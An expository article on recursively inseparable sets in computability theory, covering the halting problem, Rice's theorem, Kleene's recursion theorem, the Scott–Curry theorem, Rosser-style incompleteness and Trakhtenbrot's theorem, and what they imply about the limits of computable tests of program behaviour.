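# Recursively inseparable sets and the limits of computable tests of program behaviour

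## What does it mean for a test to separate two kinds of program?

Recursive inseparability is a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a computer program can solve with no limit on time or memory. Two sets of numbers with no member in common are recursively inseparable if no program can tell them apart by answering yes for every member of the first, no for every member of the second, and either yes or no for every other number. The concept is most directly useful when the numbers stand for programs. A test that reads a program and reports on what it does is itself a program, so results from computability theory limit what such tests can do.

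"Recursive" is an older word for "computable". The field was called recursion theory until the late 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, and both words are still used. *Recursive inseparability of classical theories of a binary predicate and non-classical logics* (2025) uses "recursive", while the textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) uses "computably inseparable" for the same property.

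### Programs as numbers

We fix one programming language. Every program in it is a finite string of characters, which we can read as a numeral with one digit per character. The natural number e that this numeral represents is the program's index. By convention, strings that are not valid programs count as programs that run forever. Inputs and outputs are also natural numbers. We write φ_e for the function that program e computes, so φ_e(x) is the output of program e on input x.

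The number e is the index of a program, and φ_e is the program's behaviour, meaning the function it computes. Many programs can compute the same function. For example, if a program returns x + 1, adding a line that adds 5 to x and another that subtracts 5 changes the index but not the function. Padding like this gives every computable function infinitely many indices.

Some programs do not finish on every input. Consider a program that tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until y × y equals x, and then returns y. On input 9 it returns 3. On input 10 it searches forever, so φ_e(10) is undefined. A function that is undefined on some inputs is partial. A program is total if it finishes with an answer on every input. It can be hard to tell from the code whether a program is total. For example, a program that takes a number n and searches for a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above n is total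 exactly if there are infinitely many twin primes. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, use a twin-prime search to warn against picturing every endless computation as a loop. If there were no twin primes above n, the program would examine larger and larger numbers forever without repeating itself.

A universal program U can run any program e on any input x, so that U(e, x) = φ_e(x). Interpreters for ordinary programming languages work this way. U cannot be total. To see why, let d(x) = U(x, x) + 1, and let j be a program that computes d. If U always finished, d(j) would be a number equal to φ_j(j), because j computes d, and also equal to φ_j(j) + 1, by the definition of d, which is impossible. There is no contradiction if U is partial, because program j then never finishes on input j.

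### Deciding and listing

A set of numbers is computable if some total program outputs yes on its members and no on everything else. The even numbers form a computable set. A set is computably enumerable (c.e.) if some program lists its members, in any order and possibly with repetitions. One can confirm that a number belongs to a c.e. set by waiting for it to appear on the list, but a number that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

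The standard example of a set that can be listed but is not computable is K, the set of programs that finish when given their own number as input. We can list K by running program 0 on input 0 for one step, then programs 0 and 1 on their own numbers for two steps each, then programs 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on, writing down each program that finishes. Every member of K eventually appears. But K is not computable, which follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

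Suppose, for contradiction, that a total program H takes a program e and an input x, and returns 1 if e finishes on x and 0 if it does not. Then we can write a program p that, on input n, computes H(n, n), finishes if the result is 0, and loops forever if the result is 1. When we run p on its own number, it finishes if H(p, p) is 0 and loops forever if H(p, p) is 1, so H is wrong in either case. Therefore no such H exists. The argument uses H only on pairs of the form (n, n), so it also shows that no total program decides K.

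So no program can list the programs outside K. If one could, we could run it alongside a program that lists K, wait for any given number to appear on one of the two lists, and so decide K. In 1944 Emil Post stated the general rule that a set is computable exactly if both the set and its complement are c.e.

Textbooks usually credit the halting theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the problem nor this proof. Turing's machines are designed to run forever. Turing did prove that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem that can be translated into the halting problem and back. The self-referential argument is in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, which seems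 fair because the translation is easy.

### Behaviour and code

Whether a program returns 0 on input 0 depends only on what the program does, so two programs that compute the same function either both return 0 on that input or both don't. They can still differ in properties of how they are written, such as being under 100 lines long. Adding a hundred blank lines to a program that short puts it over the limit without changing φ_e, the function it computes.

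A class of programs is extensional, or in the more usual term an "index set", if whenever φ_e and φ_i are the same function, e and i are both in the class or both outside it. Membership then depends only on the function a program computes. The total programs form an extensional class, and so do the programs that compute x + 1. The programs that finish on input 0 within a thousand steps do not, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function, even though one has to run a program to find out whether it belongs.

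The distinction matters because the halting argument does not apply to tests of code. It is easy to count a program's lines or, as Higuchi (2026) notes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, to check whether its source text contains a particular character. It is also easy, in principle, to run a program for a thousand steps and look at the result. The difficulty arises with properties of φ_e itself.

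### Separators

Let A and B be two sets of programs with no member in common. A separator of A from B is a set S that contains all of A and none of B:

A ⊆ S and S ∩ B = ∅.

*Priority arguments and separation problems* (2018) uses the word in this sense. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, writes the two conditions as A ⊆ S ⊆ ℕ∖B, where ℕ∖B is everything outside B. A separator always exists, since A and ℕ∖B both qualify, but there may be no computable one. If a total test answers yes on all of A and no on all of B, the set of programs on which it answers yes is a computable separator. Conversely, any program that decides a separator is such a test. So A and B are recursively inseparable exactly when no such test exists.

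The definition puts no condition at all on programs that lie in neither A nor B. Let A be the programs that return 0 on input 0 and B the programs that return 1 on input 0, and take five small programs:

| Program | Result on input 0 | Class | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return 0 | 0 | A | yes | yes |
| return x × x | 0 | A | yes | yes |
| return 1 | 1 | B | no | no |
| return x + 1 | 1 | B | no | no |
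| loop forever | none | neither | yes | no |

Both tests separate the A programs from the B programs, but only Test 2 decides membership in A. A separating test may accept or reject the looping program, whereas a membership test must reject it because it does not return 0.

This freedom can make two sets easy to separate even when neither is computable. Let A′ be the programs that begin with a comment and finish on input 0, and let B′ be the programs that do not begin with a comment and finish on input 0. Neither set is computable. To find out whether program e finishes on input x, one could write a new program that opens with a comment, ignores its own input and runs e on x, and then test whether the new program belongs to A′. A total test for A′ would therefore solve the halting problem, and the same argument without the comment works for B′. Yet a test that only checks whether a program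 begins with a comment separates A′ from B′.

As *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* notes, if A is computable, A itself separates the two sets, and if B is computable, ℕ∖B does. Inseparable sets must therefore both be non-computable. But two non-computable sets can still be separable, as A′ and B′ are. Inseparability is stronger than both sets being non-computable, because it rules out even a test that is allowed to give either answer on programs outside the two classes. The programs that return 0 on input 0 and those that return 1 on input 0 are inseparable.

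### One test for all programs

Everything so far concerns uniform tests, meaning a single test that has to work for every program in the two classes. If each program may have its own test, a correct one always exists. For any program in A or B, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. For any finite collection of programs, a lookup table with the right answers is a correct test. An impossibility theorem about uniform tests therefore leaves open whether someone can establish what one particular program does, using a proof specific to that program.

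Problems about a single program are not always easy, though, because a lookup table works only when the list of questions is finite. Hamkins and Nenu observe that Davis posed the halting problem separately for each machine, asking on which inputs that machine stops. If the machine is the universal program U, its inputs are pairs (e, x), so the question covers every program.

### Tests that run forever and tests that decline to answer

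A total test always finishes and always answers yes or no. One can weaken this demand in two ways, and they behave very differently.

A partial decider is right on every program in A and in B but may run forever on others. A simple one for the classes in the table runs the given program on input 0, then answers yes if the result is 0 and no if it is 1. It runs forever on the looping program. More generally, as Imamura notes, a partial decider exists whenever A and B are disjoint c.e. sets, since one can list both and wait for the program to appear in one of the lists. Part of the difficulty is therefore the requirement that the test finish on programs in neither class, where its answer does not matter. Complexity theorists study a closely related task under the name of promise problems, but the usual definition there lets an algorithm run forever on inputs that break the promise, whereas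 recursive inseparability concerns tests that must halt on every program.

An abstaining test always finishes, but it has a third answer, "don't know". For example, it could run the given program on input 0 for a million steps, answer yes or no if the program has returned 0 or 1 by then, and otherwise answer "don't know". This test is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong yes or a wrong no. A test that always abstains is also sound, so we also need to consider a test's coverage, the set of programs on which it answers yes or no. Inseparability limits coverage as well.

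Imamura strictly distinguishes abstention from non-termination, with good reason. A user can see the output "don't know" and act on it, but when a test is still running after an hour, the user can't tell from the delay alone whether it is about to answer or never will.

### Programs that use their own code

Proofs about tests of programs often need a program that refers to itself, as p did in the halting argument. There p received its own number from outside. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can do without this help. In its usual form the theorem concerns a total computable function f that turns programs into programs. For every such f there is a program e with

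φ_e = φ_{f(e)}.

However f rewrites programs, at least one program e behaves the same after the rewriting, though f(e) need not equal e. For example, f(n) = n + 1 changes every number, but some two consecutive numbers must still have programs that compute the same function. A second form of the theorem is often easier to use. For any program g with two inputs, there is a program e such that φ_e(y) = g(e, y) for every y, with both sides undefined on the same inputs. We can therefore write a program as if its own number were already available to it.

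That sounds circular, since the number depends on the finished text. A program that prints itself shows why it is not. In the language Python, one line suffices:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The quoted string is a template with a gap, marked %r. The final command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and the output is the whole line, character for character. The program contains a description of most of its text and a rule for completing that description, so it can rebuild its text without opening its own file. Instead of printing the rebuilt text, it can count the characters, run the text with an interpreter, or pass it to any other procedure g.

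The general proof uses the same device. For each number x, let q(x) be the program that, on input z, computes φ_x(x) and then runs the resulting program on z. The text of q(x) can be written down mechanically, so q is a total computable function even when the program q(x) never halts. Let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x, and let e = q(b). Then e behaves like the program φ_b(b) = f(q(b)) = f(e).

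The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly lists K, the set of programs that finish on their own number, as an index set. K is not extensional. By the recursion theorem, there is a program n that finishes on input n and on no other input, so n is in K. The entry gives this example later. A padded copy of n computes the same function but has a different number, so it runs forever on its own number and is not in K.

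A program can also compute its own source code, run a test on it, and produce an output that depends on the result. If the test is total, it always returns a result, so the program can be written to contradict that result.

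## Why can no test that always answers separate two kinds of behaviour?

Let f and g be two different computable functions, either of which may be undefined on some inputs. Let A and B be disjoint sets of programs, where A includes every program for f and B includes every program for g. Then A and B are recursively inseparable, meaning that no computable test that always answers says yes on all of A and no on all of B.

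The proof constructs a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Suppose T is a total test that answers yes on A and no on B. Choose a program a that computes f and a program b that computes g. By the recursion theorem there is a program e that carries out these steps on any input y:

1. Run T on e.
2. If T answers yes, run b on y and return the result.
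3. If T answers no, run a on y and return the result.

Because T is total, step 1 always finishes. Its outcome does not depend on y, so e takes the same branch on every input. If T answers yes on e, then φ_e = g, so e belongs to B and the correct answer is no. If T answers no on e, then φ_e = f, so e belongs to A and the correct answer is yes. T is wrong about e in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that T separates A from B.

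The error always falls on a program inside the two classes, since e computes either f or g.

### An example

Let f be the function that returns 0 on every input and g the function that returns 1 on every input. The program e is then very short:

```
program e, on input y:
    answer = T(code of e)
    if answer is "yes":
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose the test T answers yes if a program's text contains "return 0" and no otherwise. The text of e contains "return 0", so T answers yes. Program e then returns 1 on every input, so the correct answer was no.

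A test that runs the program does no better. Suppose T runs the program on input 0 for up to a million steps, answers yes if it has returned 0 by then, and answers no otherwise. When e runs T on e's code, T simulates e, which starts by running T. Simulating a run takes at least as many steps as the run itself, so e cannot finish within the million steps that T allows. T therefore answers no, and e then returns 0 on every input, so the correct answer was yes.

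If we repair either test by adding e to a list of exceptions or by raising the limit to a billion steps, we get a new program T′. The same recipe then produces a new program e′ on which T′ is wrong.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) lists only three ingredients for the construction: the ability to run either of two given programs, the ability to decide which one to run, and self-reference. A partial decider T may never make that decision. If T runs forever on e, then e runs forever on every input, so φ_e is defined nowhere. When f and g are the constant functions 0 and 1, such an e computes neither of them, and no contradiction follows.

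The case is different when f is the function defined nowhere. If T runs forever on e, then e computes f, so T should have answered yes. So even a partial decider cannot tell programs that never finish on any input from programs that always return 1.

### Rice's theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind, which Rice published in 1953, concerns a single class. An extensional class is non-trivial if it contains some programs but not all of them. Rice's theorem states that no non-trivial extensional class A is computable. It follows from the theorem about pairs when B is the complement of A. Since A is non-trivial, it contains a program for some function f, and B contains a program for some function g. Since A is extensional, A contains every program for f and B contains every program for g. The pair therefore satisfies the conditions above, so no computable set separates A from B. Since A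 itself separates them, A is not computable.

Rice's theorem covers many questions about program behaviour. In the lecture notes *Rice's Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2024) shows that no total program can decide whether the set of strings a Turing machine accepts is empty, whether it is finite, or whether it contains the string 0100. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, describe the theorem in terms of groups of programs, where two programs are in the same group exactly when they compute the same function. No collection of whole groups is computable, apart from the empty collection and the collection of all groups.

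Textbooks usually prove Rice's theorem from the halting problem. To find out whether program p finishes on input x, we write a program q that, on input y, first runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs b on y. If p finishes on x, then q computes the same function as b. If it does not, q never finishes on any input. A total test for an extensional class that contains b but not the programs that never finish would therefore solve the halting problem. If the class does contain the programs that never finish, the same argument works for its complement. Hadzilacos's proof follows this pattern, with "accepts" in place of "finishes".

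This argument always compares a behaviour with the behaviour of never finishing. That comparison is enough to prove Rice's theorem, because every extensional class contains either all the programs that never finish or none of them, but it is not enough to show that the constants 0 and 1 are inseparable. If p runs forever on x, then q computes neither constant, and a separating test may give either answer on q, so we can't use the answer to determine whether p finishes on x. The self-referential program e avoids this difficulty because it always computes f or g. In *Scott's "A system of functional abstraction" and a variant of Rice's theorem*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Forster (2021) suggests that the logician Dana Scott may have been the first to prove a theorem of this type directly from a fixed point, in lectures at Berkeley in 1962/63. The attribution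 is tentative, because Forster was asking for earlier examples.

### What the version for pairs adds

The theorem about pairs is stronger than Rice's theorem in two ways. It allows the test to give any answer on programs outside A and B, and it applies even when the set of programs the test accepts is not extensional, as is normal for a practical test. For example, the set accepted by the million-step test is not extensional, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem about pairs still shows that the test is wrong about some program that always returns 0 or always returns 1.

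Two inseparable sets stay inseparable when enlarged, as long as they remain disjoint, because any separator for the larger sets would also separate the smaller ones. Every program for the constant 0 returns 0 on input 0, and every program for the constant 1 returns 1 on input 0. The programs that return 0 on input 0 are therefore inseparable from those that return 1 on it. For the same reason, the programs that return an even number on input 17 are inseparable from those that return an odd number on it.

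An equivalent form of the theorem is that if a computable set S contains every program for one function f, then S contains at least one program for every computable function. Otherwise S would separate the programs for f from the programs for some g. In fact, S contains infinitely many programs for each g. If there were only finitely many, deleting them from S would leave a computable set that separates the programs for f from those for g.

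All of this assumes an ordinary programming language, in which one can mechanically build one program into another. It is not enough for every computable function to have a program. *Computability in partial combinatory algebras* (2019) discusses a Friedberg numbering, in which each computable function has exactly one number and a single program can still run program number e on any input. One can then test whether a program computes the constant 0 by comparing its number with c, that function's only number. The recursion theorem also fails. If d is any other number, the rule that sends c to d and every other number to c changes every number, and therefore every function. The numbering lacks a computable way to fix one input of a program and find the resulting program's number. Ordinary languages allow this, since one can write the fixed value into the program's text.

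### The proof in Isabelle

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and the Archive of Formal Proofs is a library of proofs written for it. Felgenhauer (2026), in *Minsky Machines*, an entry in the archive, proves a version of the theorem for c.e. sets. Write W_k for the c.e. set with number k, which we can think of as the set of inputs on which program k finishes. Felgenhauer's lemma states that for any n and m the sets

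{k : W_k = W_n} and {k : W_k = W_m}

are recursively inseparable. The lemma does not require W_n and W_m to differ. If they are equal, the two sets of numbers coincide, and trivially nothing separates a non-empty set from itself.

Felgenhauer's proof builds its self-reference by hand. Suppose a computable set X contains every number of W_n and no number of W_m. For any q, let s(q, q) be the number of the set of all x such that the pair (q, x) is in W_q. Now collect the pairs (q, x) that meet one of two conditions:

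- s(q, q) is in X, and x is in W_m;
- s(q, q) is not in X, and x is in W_n.

Because X is computable, some program lists these pairs, so they form a c.e. set. Let q be the number of that set, and let k = s(q, q). Then W_k equals W_m if k is in X, and W_n if it is not. Both cases contradict the choice of X. This is the same construction as before, with k in place of e.

The constant functions 0 and 1 are both defined on every input, so we cannot distinguish them by the inputs on which their programs finish. To get the result for functions, we instead represent a function f by its graph, the c.e. set of all pairs (x, f(x)). Given the number of any c.e. set of pairs, we can write a program that, on input x, lists the set until a pair beginning with x appears and then returns the second member of that pair. If the set is the graph of f, the program computes f. A total test that separated programs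 for f from programs for g would therefore also separate the numbers of their graphs, which the lemma rules out.

The opening commentary in *Recursive_Inseparability*, the file that contains these lemmas, mistakenly states that a set is computable if it and its complement are recursively inseparable. The word should be "separable". A later lemma correctly states that a set is computable exactly if it and its complement are not recursively inseparable. Isabelle checks the lemmas but not the commentary, so the mistake does not affect the proof.

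### The Scott–Curry theorem

The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. A term is a variable, a function written λx.M, or one term applied to another. Each step of a computation replaces (λx.M)N with M, substituting N for x. Two terms are convertible if a series of these replacements, each made forwards or backwards, turns one into the other.

A set of terms is closed under conversion if it contains every term convertible to any of its members. By the Scott–Curry theorem, any two disjoint, non-empty sets of this kind are recursively inseparable once terms are coded as numbers. Scott proved the theorem in 1963. Haskell Curry independently found a slightly less general form and published it in 1969.

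The proof again constructs an input that the test gets wrong. Let a be a term in A and b a term in B, and suppose a computable test answers yes on every term in A and no on every term in B. Some lambda term represents this test. We can then build a term G that takes the code number of a term and yields b if the test answers yes on that term and a if it answers no. The lambda calculus version of the recursion theorem provides a term X convertible to G applied to the code number of X. If the test answers yes on X, then X is convertible to b and belongs to B. If the test answers no, then X is convertible to a and belongs to A.

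It follows that no total program decides whether two terms are convertible. Let A be the set of terms convertible to a, and B the set of terms convertible to some b outside A. A program that decided convertibility would decide membership in A, so A would be a computable set separating A from B. *Lambda theories of effective lambda models* gives the theorem in a form closer to Rice's: a set closed under conversion is trivial if both it and its complement are c.e.

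Convertible terms always compute the same function, but two terms can do so without being convertible. For example, one can add m and n by applying the successor function m times to n or n times to m. Both methods give the right sum for all numbers, but the lambda terms that express them are not convertible. The Scott–Curry theorem can therefore apply to a set that contains only some of the terms for a function, so inseparability can hold even when membership depends on how a term computes its result.

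### Properties of code and of running

Hadzilacos gives the example of deciding whether a Turing machine has exactly 15 states, which can be done by counting them. The theorem about pairs does not apply because no function is computed only by 15-state machines. Adding a state that such a machine never enters gives a 16-state program for the same function.

A total test can even decide some facts about how a machine runs. Another of Hadzilacos's examples is whether a Turing machine ever moves left when it starts on an empty tape. Until it first moves left, every new cell it reaches is blank, so its next step depends only on its state and the symbol under its head. There are finitely many combinations of state and symbol, so the test can run the machine for one step more than the number of combinations. If the machine has neither stopped nor moved left by then, some combination has occurred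 twice, and the machine will repeat the same moves forever. Yet no total test decides whether a machine that starts on an empty tape ever stops.

Running time is harder to place. Merge sort takes time proportional to n log n to sort a list of length n, and insertion sort takes time proportional to n² in the worst case. Both compute the same function, so neither Rice's theorem nor the theorem about pairs rules out a test that tells programs with these two running times apart. But the program that does the opposite still works. Suppose T is a total test that answers yes on every sorting program with running time proportional to n log n and no on every sorting program with running time proportional to n²:

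```
program e, on input list y:
    answer = T(code of e)
    if answer is "yes":
        return insertion_sort(y)
    else:
        return merge_sort(y)
```

Running T on the code of e may take a very long time, but it takes the same time for every list y, so it matters less as the lists get longer and does not change how fast the running time grows. T is wrong again, because e is a sorting program whose time grows like n² if T answers yes and like n log n if T answers no.

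Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, use the same two sorting methods as an illustration and trace the general approach to Asperti. Complexity theorists usually define a complexity class as a set of functions, such as those that some program can compute in time n². This gives an extensional property of programs, since a slow program belongs to the class if another program computes the same function within the time bound. Asperti instead worked with "complexity cliques". A clique that contains a program also contains every other program that computes the same function with the same growth in running time or memory. Asperti proved versions of the recursion theorem and Rice's theorem for cliques.

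These versions need extra assumptions about running time. Writing a fixed input into a program must not change how its running time grows, and the time to run two programs in succession must grow like the sum of their times. There must also be a "fair" universal program, an interpreter whose running time on any program grows like that program's own. Single-tape Turing machines have fair universal programs, although Baldan and colleagues could find only folklore to support this, and multi-tape machines seem not to have them.

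Moyen and Simonsen weakened a different condition. According to Baldan and colleagues, Moyen and Simonsen call a set of programs partially extensional if it contains every program for at least one function, and they showed that a set is not computable if both it and its complement are partially extensional. For ordinary input-output behaviour, this restates the theorem about pairs. They then replaced "computes the same function" with other equivalence relations on programs. Their proof needs a family of computable functions that rewrite programs. For any two programs a and b, the family must contain a function f such that the programs f turns into equivalents of a are inseparable from those it turns into equivalents of b. The inseparability then carries over to the equivalents of a and the equivalents of b themselves.

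Baldan and colleagues showed that such a family exists if and only if every computable set containing one whole equivalence class also contains a member of every other class. When this holds, the rewriting functions can leave every program unchanged.

They also found two conditions that are easier to check. The first is that a fair universal program exists, where the interpreter must now preserve whichever property is in question. The second is that there is a mechanical way to write a program that runs b on a fixed input x and then hands the result to a, so that the combined program has the same property as a with that result already filled in. Growth in running time satisfies the second condition on suitable machines, because running b on x adds only a fixed amount of time. Under these two conditions the recursion theorem holds for the property, and the theorem about computable sets follows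 from it. One consequence is that every program transformation, however destructive, leaves the growth rate of at least one program's running time unchanged.

### Unavoidable false alarms

Suppose a cautious test must raise an alarm on every program that always returns 1, but may also raise false alarms. The programs that set off the alarm form a computable set that contains every program for the constant 1. By the argument above, this set also contains infinitely many programs for every other computable function. An alarm alone therefore does not let us rule out any computable function.

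Baldan and colleagues extend this to properties of how programs run. As long as their two conditions hold, any computable set that contains every program with one value of a property also contains false positives with every other value. One of their examples is a verifier that answers 1 only for programs whose running time grows at least as fast as n³, and 0 when it cannot confirm this. The verifier must answer 0 on every program that runs in constant time, so it must also answer 0 on some program from every other growth class, including some whose running time grows exponentially. The theorem does not establish how common such programs are in practice, and a verifier may fail only on programs that nobody would write.

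Some properties have no fair interpreter. For these, Baldan and colleagues offer a second set of conditions. It keeps the requirement about combined programs and adds that one must be able to choose between two programs according to the value of an extra input, and to give a program an input that it ignores, without changing the property of interest. They apply these conditions to simple flow charts that can set a variable to 0, copy one variable to another, copy a variable and add 1, and continue along a path only if two variables are equal or a variable has a given value. These charts can compute every computable function. It follows that no total test decides whether a given non-trivial condition on the variables holds at a chosen point of the chart for all inputs. It would be useful for software tools to answer questions of this type, such as whether a variable can be 0 just before the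 program divides by it, or whether some part of the code can ever run.

Not every property fits. The number of different variables that a program accesses during a run fails the requirement about combined programs. Exact step counts, such as finishing in exactly n² + 2 steps, are also a problem. A program that begins by testing its own code uses extra steps on the test, so it cannot simply copy another program's step count. Baldan and colleagues think that such properties can hardly fit their framework, but they do not prove it impossible.

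## How are recursively inseparable sets built?

The simplest recursively inseparable sets come from running every program on its own number. Let K0 be the set of programs that return 0 on their own number, and K1 the set of programs that return 1 on it:

K0 = {e : φ_e(e) = 0} and K1 = {e : φ_e(e) = 1}.

Both sets are c.e., since we can list them in the same way as K. They have no member in common, because a program returns at most one result on a given input.

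Suppose a total program t separates them, returning 1 on every member of K0 and 0 on every member of K1. If t returns 1 on its own number, then t belongs to K1 and should have returned 0. If it returns 0, then t belongs to K0 and should have returned 1. Either answer is wrong, so no such program exists. *Math 6010* (2023), a problem sheet for a University of Colorado course, sets this proof as an exercise.

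The argument applies directly only to tests that write 1 for yes and 0 for no. A test that writes 0 for yes and 1 for no may be right about itself, but swapping its outputs gives a program t to which the argument applies, so t is wrong about t. The original test is also wrong about t, because the two tests give the same yes-or-no answer for every program.

This argument doesn't need the recursion theorem, because the input to t is already t's own number. But K0 and K1, like K, are not extensional. To prove inseparability for classes of behaviours, we need a way to transfer inseparability from K0 and K1 to other pairs of sets.

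### Carrying inseparability to another pair

Let A and B be recursively inseparable, and let C and D be disjoint. Suppose a total computable function h sends every member of A into C and every member of B into D. Then C and D are recursively inseparable. If a computable set S separated C from D, then the set of x with h(x) in S would separate A from B, and we could decide that set by computing h(x) and checking whether it is in S.

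Smullyan (1963), in *Pseudo-uniform reducibility*, points out that h may send numbers in neither A nor B anywhere, even into C or D. The more familiar kind of reduction from A to C also requires h to send every number outside A to a number outside C.

As an example, take two different computable functions f and g, with programs a and b that compute them. For each number e, let h(e) be the following program:

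```
program h(e), on input y:
    r = result of running program e on input e
    if r is 0: run a on y and return the result
    if r is 1: run b on y and return the result
    otherwise: loop forever
```

We can write down this text for any e, even if the program never finishes, so h is total. If e is in K0, then h(e) computes f, and if e is in K1, then it computes g. The programs for f and those for g are therefore inseparable, which gives a second proof of the theorem for behaviours.

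The textbook reduction from the halting problem could not do this, because it distinguishes only halting from not halting. K0 and K1 provide two ways to halt, one for each behaviour.

One-way maps are especially useful when nobody knows what happens outside the two sets. Kuznetsov (2019), in *Action Logic is Undecidable*, used one to settle Dexter Kozen's 1994 question of whether a program can decide which inequalities can be proved in action logic. Action logic is a system for deriving inequalities between algebraic expressions, with operations that include product, division and iteration.

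Kuznetsov started from two recursively inseparable sets of pairs, where each pair is a machine and an input. In one set the machine halts on the input, and in the other it enters a designated state and stays there forever without changing its tape. From any machine and input, one can construct an inequality that is provable in action logic if the machine gets stuck in this way and not provable if it halts. If the machine runs forever in some other way, Kuznetsov had no good way to tell whether the inequality is provable. But a program that decided provability in action logic would still separate the two sets, so no such program exists.

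### A race between two programs

Kleene (1950), in *A Symmetric Form of Gödel's Theorem*, built an inseparable pair of sets, C0 and C1, by comparing which of two programs finishes first. Every positive integer x determines two programs, numbered p and q, where p is the number of times 2 divides x and q is the number of times 3 divides x. Both programs run on input x in parallel, one step at a time. If p finishes first, x goes into C1, and if q finishes first, x goes into C0. If they tie or neither finishes, x goes into neither set. C0 and C1 are therefore disjoint and c.e.

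Now let D0 and D1 be any disjoint c.e. sets such that D0 contains C0 and D1 contains C1. Choose a program p that finishes exactly on the members of D0 and a program q that finishes exactly on the members of D1, and let

t = 2^p · 3^q.

If t were in D0, then p would finish on t and q would not, because D0 and D1 are disjoint. So p would win the race, which would put t in C1 and hence in D1, and this is impossible because t is in D0. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, t is not in D1 either.

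So D0 and D1 never cover all the numbers. A computable separator and its complement would be two disjoint c.e. sets that cover all the numbers, so C0 and C1 have no computable separator. Kleene's proof also gives the uncovered number t explicitly. Kleene traces the idea to a method Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### Provable and refutable sentences

Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. A sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms, refutable if its negation does, and undecided if neither does. Once we number the sentences, the provable ones and the refutable ones form two c.e. sets, because a program can work through all possible proofs. If the axioms are consistent, the two sets are disjoint.

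In 1931 Gödel constructed an undecided sentence, but besides consistency, his proof assumed that the axioms never prove that some number has a property while also proving, case by case, that each of 0, 1, 2 and so on lacks it. Rosser removed this extra assumption by comparing two searches. With all proofs listed in a fixed order, his sentence R amounts to "if there is a proof of R, there is an earlier proof of the negation of R".

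Suppose R is provable and its first proof is nth on the list. By consistency, R's negation has no proof. Peano arithmetic can check the first n proofs one by one, so it proves that R has a proof with no earlier proof of its negation. This contradicts R, so Peano arithmetic would also refute R.

Now suppose that R is refutable, and that the mth proof is a proof of its negation. Peano arithmetic can prove that none of the first m proofs is a proof of R, so that any proof of R must come later. This implies R, so Peano arithmetic would also prove R. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent by assumption, R is neither provable nor refutable.

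The same comparison shows that the provable and refutable sentences are inseparable. Let A and B be disjoint c.e. sets, each with a program that lists it. For each number x, let ρ(x) be the sentence "x appears on the list of A, and has not appeared on the list of B by then". If x is in A, Peano arithmetic can prove ρ(x) from a record of both listings up to the point where x appears. If x is in B, a similar record shows that x has appeared on the list of B and not yet on the list of A, so Peano arithmetic can refute ρ(x). A computable set that separated the provable sentences from the refutable ones would therefore give a computable set separating A from B, which is impossible when A and B are K0 and K1.

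The simpler sentence "x is in A" would not always work, because for some x in B, Peano arithmetic might be unable to prove that x never appears on the list of A. Comparing the two lists requires checking only finitely many steps. Kurahashi and Visser call this device witness comparison in *Pour-El's Landscape*.

Far weaker axioms are enough. Cheng (2022), in *Effective Inseparability and Some Applications in Meta-Mathematics*, describes a theory without induction called R (unrelated to Rosser's sentence R), due to Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson. Its axioms give the correct sum and product of any two particular numbers and state that any two different particular numbers are unequal. They also state, for each particular number n, that anything at most n is one of 0, 1, …, n and that every number is either at most n or at least n. Any two disjoint c.e. sets can be mapped into the provable and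 refutable sentences of this theory, respectively.

So no total program decides which sentences Peano arithmetic proves, since the provable sentences would otherwise form a computable separator. Adding axioms does not help if the theory stays consistent, because the new provable and refutable sets contain the old ones and are still disjoint. No consistent extension with c.e. axioms can prove or refute every sentence either. If one did, we could decide provability in it by waiting for a proof of the sentence or of its negation.

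In 1958 Smullyan found a condition for recursive inseparability that does not require comparing two searches. A formula F with one free variable defines a set in a theory if F(n) is provable for every n in the set and refutable for every n outside it. Smullyan showed that if a theory is consistent and every computable set is definable in it, then the set of provable sentences and the set of refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. He restates this theorem in the 1963 paper.

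To prove it, list the formulas with one free variable as F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on. Suppose a computable set S contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. Let A be the set of all i for which F_i(i) is not in S. A is computable, so some formula F_k defines it.

- If k is in A, then F_k(k) is provable and therefore in S, so k is not in A.
- If k is not in A, then F_k(k) is refutable and therefore not in S, so k is in A.

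Both cases lead to a contradiction. The argument is the same as for K0 and K1, with formulas in place of programs. It applies F_k only to the number k, so the 1963 paper weakens the assumption. For each computable set A, it only requires some k for which F_k(k) is provable if k is in A and refutable if k is not in A.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

A first-order formula is valid if it is true in every model, where a model is a non-empty collection of objects with whatever relations the formula mentions. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in the early 1950s that the valid formulas are recursively inseparable from the formulas that are false in some finite model.

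Both sets are c.e., because we can find the valid formulas by searching through proofs and those in the other set by searching through finite models. Some formulas belong to neither set, because they are true in every finite model but false in an infinite one. An example is "if a relation is transitive and relates no object to itself, then some object is not related to anything", which is false for "less than" on the natural numbers.

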